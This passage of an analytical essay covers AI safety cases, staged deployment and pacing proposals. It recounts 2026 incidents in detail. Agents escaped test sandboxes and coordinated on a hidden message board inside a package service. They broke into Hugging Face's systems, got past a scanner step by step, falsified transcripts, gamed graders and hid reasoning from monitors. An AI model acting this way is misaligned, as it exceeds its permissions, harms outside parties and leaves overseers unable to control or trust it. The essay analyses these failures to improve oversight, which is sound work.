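Most of this work concerns release, but agents can also cause harm during training. On 28 September 2026, eight days after the isolation failure that halted its training, OpenAI published initial guidelines for the safety cases it thinks developers should write before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. It acknowledged that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

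OpenAI's technical guidelines cover alignment training, isolation and monitoring, according to the financial journalist 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Under these guidelines, developers should review the training data, repair tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour. They should keep attacking their own sandboxes to find flaws, and store tamper-proof records of every agent run. The monitors should catch a high share of the known kinds of misalignment. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

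That last rule might not have shortened the September failure, because most of the delay came after someone had started checking the alert.

The operating rules are meant to make it easier to reject a training run. After the training team writes its safety case, another staff member looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissenting report. The training team must respond to the report. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company should be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

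Leaders responsible for a training run are also accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews take this into account, according to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). This gives them a reason to prevent incidents, but may also give them a reason to play down any that occur.

OpenAI's rules for investigations partly address that. After a serious misalignment incident, researchers should run experiments to find out how training produced the behaviour. Staff can request the original records and samples from the misaligned model. The company should notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings when the investigation ends. IT之家 adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. Without such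 a record, the misaligned model's faults could spread to another model whose safety case looked sound.

OpenAI said it was already putting the guidelines into practice and expected to revise them.

### The objection from assurance engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case but neglected much of the method behind it. The researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in other dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this comparison gives no reason to expect the same benefits unless the researchers also adopt those industries' techniques.

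Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI researchers start safety cases too late. Engineers in these industries begin a safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system, while AI researchers mostly use one to justify releasing a finished model, on the grounds that tests found no serious problem. They give the example of aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and not merely because the test planes did not crash.

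They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. One published template links evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is sufficient. The invoicing company would make the same mistake if it used the 300 harmful changes in its evaluation to support a claim about the changes its agent would make, without explaining why the two are similar enough.

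Feakins and colleagues want developers to base the safety case on a risk assessment that starts before development and continues until the system is withdrawn, much like the one Campos and colleagues describe. The assessment could lead developers to change the model itself. For example, a developer worried about biological weapons might alter the training. A developer considering a new architecture would ask in advance whether better performance justified reasoning that people could not read. With this approach, the invoicing company would have decided which code the agent may change, and only then built a monitor.

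They are right about the timing, which OpenAI's guidelines only partly follow. The guidelines apply before a reinforcement learning run continues, when the developer has already chosen the architecture and most of the training data.

It is less clear how well the established methods will work for AI, because hazard analysis is hard for a general-purpose model. The evidence from other industries is also thinner than their long use of safety cases suggests. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that few empirical studies have tested this.

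### When the author benefits from the conclusion

A safety case can also become what safety engineers call *paper safety*, a document that serves only to approve a decision already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they damage how people reason about risk. He would prefer developers to focus on gathering evidence. A team that needs a safety case to launch its product will naturally look for evidence that the product is safe, and may stop looking once it has enough.

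Insiders have described this kind of pressure at OpenAI. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned top executives about security months before the company's models escaped from their tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He blamed the culture more than missing rules. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

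One remedy is to require authors to include the evidence against their conclusion. Under OpenAI's new guidelines, a dissenting report could have shown the reviewers the two employees' warnings, and the training team would have had to answer them.

Developers can also state in advance what would make them withdraw the safety case. The invoicing company might commit to withdrawing its case if a single harmful change gets past the monitor. If its figures were right, the chance of even one in six months would be only about 8%, so finding one would be a strong sign that they were wrong. Writing this down beforehand makes it harder to dismiss the first failure as bad luck.

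The other remedy is outside review, because employees may be afraid to disagree. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, make this point in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies. They write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly, and that safety staff depend on close work with outside experts. Wang had helped to lead OpenAI's safety case programme. The three have an obvious interest in the dispute, but dissenting reports are of little use if the people writing them fear for their jobs.

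Buhl and colleagues recommend that an independent reviewer examine the safety case before it reaches the decision-makers. They acknowledge the criticism that safety cases are so hard to write and review well that they can create false confidence. A reviewer who sees only the finished document can check its logic but not whether the authors left something out. Access to the original records and the freedom to run new tests would help. At the invoicing company, for instance, the reviewer could write a new set of harmful changes, keep them secret from the team that built the monitor, and see whether the monitor still stopped 98% of them.

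## Iterative deployment: releasing in stages and learning from use

A safety case covers one stated use, and a developer can keep that use small at first. If the invoicing company gives its coding agent to five engineers before releasing it to all 200, an error in the safety case will probably do less damage, and the company can correct the error before many people depend on the agent.

### The cycle and its conditions

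In iterative deployment, a developer repeats these steps:

1. Give a small group access to the agent for a limited kind of work.
2. Observe what the agent does.
3. Pause access if something serious goes wrong.
4. Find out why it happened.
5. Turn the failure into a new test, and add or repair safeguards.
6. Restore access, and widen it once the safeguards have held for a while.

Canary releases of ordinary software work in much the same way, except that engineers can usually find and correct the faulty code. The cause of an agent's failure may lie in its training, where it is harder to find, and the fault can return in a different form. The developer therefore has to keep the new tests and run them on every later model.

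The cycle works only if someone notices the failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that the five engineers give the agent a total of 100 tasks a day and that it does something harmful in one task out of 2,000. The chance of at least one harmful action in ten working days is 39%. If the monitor detects half of the harmful actions, the chance that the company learns of one in that time falls to 22%. Even with a perfect monitor, the company would need 60 working days to have a 95% chance of detecting at least one. Once all 200 engineers use the agent at the same rate per person, it will do something harmful about twice a day.

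The failures also have to be small enough to recover from, so a staged release has to limit what the agent can reach as well as who can use it. An agent with the password to the live database can destroy it whether the agent has five users or 200.

Finally, someone has to be able to reverse the damage. The company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it cannot get customers' data back once a stranger has copied it. Learning from experience is a poor way to deal with irreversible failures, so the developer has to prevent them before the first stage begins.

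### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI described a complete cycle of iterative deployment in July 2026. It had built a general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods, and the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. OpenAI then let a limited number of staff use the model under monitoring.

Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, it worked on a public benchmark in which entrants compete to train a small language model with the fewest steps. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox should have prevented this, but after an hour the model found a weakness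 in it and posted the results.

OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people working on the benchmark had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak did no obvious harm, since it contained only a better way to train a small model. But OpenAI could not take the information back, and it had reached the public from a model that only a few employees could use.

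In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the problem it was solving. A scanner blocked its first attempt. The model then got past the scanner in a series of steps, each of which could look acceptable on its own. It openly described what it was doing in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. The approval system was vulnerable because it judged each action separately.

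OpenAI paused access and looked for causes. One was that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long runs. When researchers trained the model to retain them, it stayed aligned for longer. They also built adversarial tests from the failures and gave users a better view of what the model had done.

The main new safeguard was a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions to assess where it is leading. It can pause the session if the model seems to be getting round a limit. The user then examines the run and can let it continue if the alarm was false.

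OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

### How good the evidence is

This is good evidence that limited use can reveal failures that tests miss. The details are easier to believe because they are awkward for OpenAI. The evidence that the repairs worked is much weaker.

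OpenAI did not publish how many situations it replayed, what share of harmful actions the monitor caught, or how many false alarms it raised. "Considerably more" could mean a rise from 20% to 50% or from 60% to 99%. A replay is also noisy, because the model does not always repeat its earlier behaviour and OpenAI could not reconstruct each situation perfectly.

There was also no comparison group. Before restoring access, OpenAI retrained the model, added a monitor and gave users more control, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed to the quiet weeks that followed. Staff who knew about the failures may also have given the model safer tasks or watched it more closely. A stronger test would have run each situation many times with both the old and the new safeguards, and included failures that the monitor's designers had not seen.

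The judgement of severity is also open to dispute. In one of the missed actions, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, and failed only because the command timed out. In another, it tried without good reason to log in to other employees' computing environments. These actions had minor effects, but a safety engineer would count them as near misses.

Only OpenAI witnessed the episode, so its conclusion that it "reinforced the value of iterative deployment" should be treated with some caution. The same facts also support the conclusion that OpenAI's tests and sandbox were not ready for this model. The Hugging Face incident became public in the same month. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, so even the first condition of the cycle was missing in that case.

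The episode is still relevant to overseeing agents in real work. A user who has to approve every step of a run that lasts for days will either give up or stop reading the requests, so oversight has to mean watching the run as a whole and interrupting it when necessary. Google's review of a million coding tasks suggests that such monitoring will mostly interrupt agents that mean no harm. Unless the user wanted the agent to get round the limit, they are often the best person to decide in those cases, because only they know what the request meant.

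### Choosing who gets access first

Staff are usually the first users, but a developer can also choose early users based on what they will do with the model. OpenAI's 2025 statement on safety and alignment listed options for models whose risks might come to outweigh their benefits. The company could limit access to trusted users, deploy the model only in constrained environments, or release tools and technologies the model had developed instead of the model itself.

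Trusted access makes most sense where the same ability serves both attack and defence. If defenders have a strong model some months before attackers have a comparable one, they can find and repair flaws in their own systems. OpenAI's Daybreak programme and its restriction of Astra's most powerful cyber tools both follow this reasoning. But the head start helps only if the repairs reach users before attackers have a comparable model.

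However, the developer learns little from vetted users about the mistakes of beginners or the methods of criminals, because most vetted users are experienced and honest. Vetting also tends to favour organisations that the developer already knows. The only IT technician at a small hospital may need the model as much as a bank's security team, but is less likely to get it.

Developers have already released a model's output without releasing the model. OpenAI announced the geometry result while the model behind it was in limited internal use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Releasing only the output works well for proofs because outsiders can check them without access to the model, but it doesn't help a customer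 who wants an agent to work in her own files.

### The case for learning from use

OpenAI's argument starts from a change in how it expects AI to develop. It used to expect artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of what people can do, to arrive suddenly. If it did, developers could learn little about it from earlier systems, and could only practise by treating those weaker systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI now gives this as its reason for initially withholding the full GPT-2.

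It has since come to see general intelligence as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If each system resembles the one before, the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. On this view, deployment helps safety because it shows developers which threats are real and gives people outside the companies time to adapt while the systems are still fairly weak. It also lets those people benefit in the meantime.

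The long-running model fits the argument well. OpenAI's tests dated from when models gave up sooner, and nobody had thought of every way a more persistent model might fail.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that iterative deployment was right for the models of early 2025, given proper precautions. He thought that OpenAI did it mainly because it was good business, and that the safety argument happened to support it too. He objected that at some point the safety argument would no longer support it.

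### When the lessons stop carrying over

The argument depends on each model resembling the last, and Mowshowitz doubts that this will continue. He expects *phase changes*, points at which precautions stop working or no longer match the threat, though he does not expect AI to go from useless to all-powerful overnight. He thinks GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 were plausible past examples, and that the most important ones are still to come.

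Mowshowitz also expects safeguards to fail together when that happens. If alignment training fails in a more capable model, safety tests become less reliable, and the model gets better at evading four later layers: the safeguards that act while it runs, monitoring, investigation and enforcement. The skills that defeat one of these layers mostly defeat the others, so he would count the four as perhaps one extra chance to stop the harm. This is a serious problem for iterative deployment, because the same change that makes failures more dangerous could also make them harder to notice.

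Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models already sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the monitors. The long-running model was easy to understand because its output described what it was doing. A model that did the same things without describing them might have passed through every stage of its release.

OpenAI's original statement partly answers this objection by calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. OpenAI has never proposed to rely on deployment alone. Someone who expects sudden changes also has a reason to release in stages, since a small first stage limits the damage if the new model turns out to be very different. Limited use of the long-running model, for example, revealed a modest jump in behaviour.

 

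That reply is weaker if a model can recognise a trial, because it could then gain wider access by behaving well under close supervision. Even without such a strategy, wider deployment brings new risks. Criminals and careless users get access only once the system is public, and large groups of agents can develop habits that single agents lack, as when cheating spread through Vaid's networks. Widening access in many small steps helps with both problems, provided the developer monitors the later stages as closely as the first.

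### Who bears the risk

A failed trial often harms people who did not agree to it. For example, an email agent that a builder chose to use might leak the contracts of clients who had no part in that choice.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to the burden of proof in the 2025 statement, which he said subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI says that it embraces uncertainty by learning from use, but Mowshowitz argues that release is a strange response to being very unsure whether a model is safe to release, especially if nobody can undo it.

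OpenAI can answer that it has since reversed the burden of proof in at least one important case, when it restricted Astra because it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It can also point to the benefits the public loses while a release is delayed, but neither answer gives the builder's clients a say.

Holding developers liable for harm to third parties might help. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with safety laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability is not enough on its own, partly because a disaster could cost far more than any company could pay.

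Mowshowitz would also let a developer be bolder with a model that it can still withdraw than with one whose weights it has published.

### What competition does to each stage

Careful observation takes time. The invoicing company needed 60 working days to have a good chance of seeing one rare failure, but a developer whose rival is about to launch a better product will be tempted to stop after ten.

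Releases can also speed up the whole industry. Mowshowitz argues that ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a surge of interest and spending and helped turn OpenAI into a product company. OpenAI may have learned a lot from ChatGPT's users, but it and everyone else then had less time to apply the lessons. Frequent releases also make it harder for any company to wait, because companies get used to releasing models as soon as they are ready.

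OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that companies can compete on safety too. He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz replies that a company has to race towards superintelligence to lead in this way, which encourages others to race too, and that even the best current practice is far from good enough.

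Competitive pressure does not always lead developers to release a model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even though it expected a major improvement. Mowshowitz judges iterative deployment by whether the developer uses it partly to find out when to stop, and the decision counts in OpenAI's favour by that standard.

### A wait between models

If lessons from one model carry over only to similar models, a developer can make those lessons more useful by taking smaller steps between models or by spending more time on each step. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

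His November essay proposes a way to do it. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and Amodei worries about *recursive self-improvement*, in which each model builds its successor without human understanding. Under his plan, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. The restriction covers only capabilities research, so the company could use the model for other work in the meantime and observe how it behaved.

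Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated what such waits would achieve, using a model of AI progress built by his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project:

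| Length of wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very wide ranges, and they generously assume that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. The second delay is longer than the wait, presumably because several models have to wait in turn. Anthropic also postponed a training run by six weeks while other research continued, which amounts to a delay of only two or three days in Lifland's model.

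The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Even on his optimistic assumption that six generations of models separate us from the most dangerous ones, six waits would add only 12 weeks. Lifland sees some value in practising the technique but wants a much longer wait.

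This reflects a disagreement about how hard the problem is. Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks that careful companies can make the risks very small and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks progress must slow for many years, far longer than the American lead over China allows. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If he is right, a wait of days will be too short.

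For learning from use alone, the difference between 14 and 90 days is considerable. A large developer runs far more tasks than the invoicing company and would see common failures within hours. But some faults take weeks to develop, and people need time to diagnose them, retrain the model and test the fix. The long-running model would hardly have completed its cycle in 14 days.

### Limits measured by perplexity

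A wait limits time, but the next model could still be a very large step. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November to limit the step itself, using a quantity called *perplexity*. It measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, then over *N* tokens:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*

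perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, the same as a uniform guess among eight tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. OpenAI published its own figures to start the process. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, according to Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

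Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the plan as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This overstates it, because a company that stopped at an agreed number would be accepting a real constraint. But he is right that a limit that moves whenever safeguards are judged sufficient is only as reliable as that judgement.

One advantage of the measure is that it is a number. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider it harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety case. But a developer could still manipulate it, for example by training a model never to use the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, and so have a high perplexity, while remaining extremely capable.

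Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures. He values loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises two of them: companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure, and they could use the time to find better training methods.

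Models can become much more capable without a lower loss. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models with public weights, capabilities at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It might achieve less, because companies under a cap would put more effort into other methods.

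Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is the most worrying for safety, because that is also the stage at which models learn to exploit their graders. Of two equally capable models, the one that owes more to reinforcement learning could be less trustworthy. Pachocki did propose using other measurements alongside perplexity, and Larsen and colleagues would include perplexity as part of a larger scheme. Those other measurements would have to cover how models behave, since its behaviour is what kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market.

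### Keeping the strongest models inside

More than two dozen sources told Mills in November 2026 that people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to release their strongest internal models at all, and that many employees no longer believed this could be done safely. One option is to keep future frontier models for internal use and give outsiders access only through products for particular fields, such as science or business. Some insiders think the problems can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models.

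If a company keeps a model internal, criminals cannot use it, competitors cannot copy its abilities from its answers, and the company can switch it off without cutting off customers. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models caused the Hugging Face incident, and agents that work for a developer's staff can reach the systems the developer uses to build its next models.

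An internal-only policy would also end much of the learning that justifies iterative deployment. Customers and independent researchers would no longer find failures that the developer had missed, and the public would know less about what AI could do. The company could still use the model to build a stronger one, which is one of the riskiest uses and the one Amodei's wait is meant to delay. Without such a wait, that work could continue with most of the observers gone.

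The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed almost the opposite rule, that developers should have to release a model publicly before using it for AI research. Outsiders would then always have access to models as strong as those used to build the next generation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, fears that this would create perverse incentives. For instance, a company eager to start its next round of research would have a reason to release a model before it was ready.

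Amodei's plan would bring in outside observers without a release. He wants every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic has begun working with some. A few evaluators cannot replace millions of users, but they could watch the internal stage as it happens and check a developer's account of its own failures. For example, they could have asked OpenAI how many situations it replayed.

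## When several layers failed: the containment incidents of 2026

The most serious known failure of this internal stage came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped the environment in which the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's technical report calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorisation. The report gives dates for almost every step, so outsiders can follow which layers failed, who noticed and what they decided.

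### The barriers around the test

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must use a specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string called the flag. The agents that did most of the damage ran on an internal research model. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

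Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access. It could install software only through Artifactory, an internal OpenAI service that fetched packages from outside.

OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block cyberattacks so it could measure the models' full abilities. Its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these tests either, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges. That left alignment training, isolation, and a general security tool that monitored the infrastructure but not the models' reasoning.

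### Eight weeks of warnings

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in the package service | None recorded |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service | Around this time, an internal team sees messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the service, and a security alert follows | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
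| 4–5 July | The service crashes under the agents' activity | Staff open an incident, find the compromise and take the service offline |
| 7 July | The service is running again after a rebuild | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8–9 July | Agents reach the internet again, and two gain control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes | None recorded |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects and stops the intrusion |
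| 19 July | A security alert reports unusual use of the service's credentials | OpenAI starts to stop the evaluations |

By late May, an internal team had seen the two behaviours that later made the attack possible. On 27 June, responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network. People in at least two parts of OpenAI had the relevant facts, but the company says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

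OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the June run continue. One possible reason is that an agent scanning a network during a hacking test looks much like an agent doing its job. If any activity outside the assigned target had automatically stopped the run, the staff would not have had to decide whether the scanning was part of the test.

The July repair dealt with the flaws that responders had found. They blocked the vulnerable functions, removed a credential that many agents shared, and reported the main flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. But they kept the service, and within a day of the restart, agents had found another way to reach the internet through it. In Kletz's terms, OpenAI had added protection around the hazard without removing it. OpenAI removed the service from this research environment only after the attack.

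Another layer held briefly. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of its virtual machine tried to reach the internet, and the network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the package service.

At Hugging Face, agents ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access in several clusters. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

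OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and its staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors, and gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. On 20 July, the two companies compared the stolen credentials and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role a day later.

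### Why the layers failed together

The package service was a common cause of failure. OpenAI had meant to separate the agents from one another and from the internet, but agents could get past both barriers through the service because they all used it and it had an outside connection.

Training may have made the agents' behaviour worse. The research model was in training while the message board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI later reviewed the model's reasoning from one training run and found that the agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on. Serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, also rose sharply.

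Some of this behaviour had earned rewards. One agent, told to recreate a software library without seeing the original, obtained the original and copied it, and the grader gave it a high score. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took administrator rights, changed the time and received its reward. If the model learned from such cases, the containment failures of May and June contributed to its behaviour in July.

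The test gave the agents another reason to look for a way out, because 198 of its 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). Part of this difference may arise because agents that solve their tasks quickly have less time to explore. Agents that had more room to reason were also more likely to find and join the board.

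OpenAI now wants to reward models for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This should help if the model can tell that a task is impossible. But evaluators also need tasks at the edge of what a model can do, and a model that stops too readily on these would look less capable than it is.

Alignment training did not fail in every agent. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. One hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, but proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Cheating spread among Vaid's agents in a similar way. Testing agents individually would not have revealed that they could influence each other to misbehave.

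### Would the usual safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI says that the safeguards in its products would have detected the activity. Its evidence comes from tests after the incident:

- The misuse classifiers would have flagged the models' answers in ExploitGym as unsafe.
- Agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products.
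- Auto-Review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.
- The chain-of-thought monitoring in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

These results are plausible, but they come from the company whose safeguards are in question, and it calls some of the experiments preliminary. The company also improved its monitors to recognise this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so they may be worse at detecting behaviour of a new kind.

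Leaving the classifiers on would have blocked the hacking that the test was supposed to measure. Auto-Review is a better candidate, since a reviewer could allow attacks on the assigned target and block everything else. But if the hundredfold reduction applied equally to the 700 attackers, about seven would still remain, and the message board let one agent's discovery help all the others.

The claim about monitoring has a different weakness. A day's warning would have been enough only if someone had acted on it, and the June alert came two weeks before the break-in, yet the run continued. OpenAI later required staff to pause a run unless they can show that the alert is false. That rule may matter as much as the better monitor.

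### Where the independent report differs

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. They confirmed much of OpenAI's account, including the message board, the role of impossible tasks and the agents' awareness that the attack was outside their assignment. Their account differs from OpenAI's mainly on the agents' goals.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. But according to METR and Redwood, the agents had already found a general way to produce the flags within four hours. The agents wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. In METR's view, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In its August account, OpenAI largely accepted this and added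 that the extra effort had not improved the agents' scores.

Agents that try to deceive a grader have a reason to attack anything that records or judges their behaviour, including the monitors. Moving the answers somewhere safer might have removed the temptation if the agents had only been trying to get the answers. Trying to deceive a grader does not necessarily mean that the agents were hostile to people. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means the model had developed malicious goals.

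The two accounts also seem to conflict on whether agents managed to falsify records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if they refer to different records or different attempts. Developers that rely on transcripts as evidence would want to know which explanation is correct.

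METR had a short time to review more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts. It delegated much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, so its counts are approximate. It did not check the claims in OpenAI's technical report, so it cannot confirm that production safeguards would have worked or explain why people missed the early signals.

### The pauses and the escape of 20 September

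On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's hacking abilities. The repairs included stricter sandboxes, two separate layers of network isolation, and the new monitoring chain.

On 20 September, a research model working on an information-search task found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. Kahn reports that this was the first escape OpenAI had disclosed since the August repairs. An alert came within 15 minutes and a person responded three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The automatic shutdown had failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), and someone stopped the run by hand.

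| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| From internet access to the alert that led to a stop | 11½ days, counted from 8 July | Within 15 minutes |
| From that alert to the stop | 5½ hours until staff began stopping runs | About 2½ hours |
| Known effect outside OpenAI | Break-in at Hugging Face and use of accounts on four other services | Queries to a public chatbot |
| Public disclosure | 1 day after OpenAI found the connection | 5 days after the escape |

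Detection became about a thousand times faster, while stopping the run became only about twice as fast. The people who responded in September noticed a clear alert within minutes, but the tool they needed did not work. An automatic stop is a layer of defence, and a developer that has not tested it on a live run does not know whether it works. OpenAI's later Control Room system addresses this weakness.

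The 15-minute figure also covers only the attempt that the monitors caught. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that a later review found the model had tried the same route at other times without triggering an alert.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and all tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It added two independent controls, either of which would have blocked this escape. It also decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run with more alignment training. Starting again is expensive, but sensible if the July incident began with behaviour the model had learned in training. OpenAI later resumed frontier training offline.

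Transluce, an independent AI research firm, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the weekend of 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to Kahn's questions about this.

Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The September escape partly supports this view, because it happened after weeks of security work. But it did far less damage than the July incident, plausibly in part because the alert came faster. The model's aim may have mattered just as much, because it was trying to answer a research question rather than carry out a hacking test.

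### Anthropic, Meta and Google

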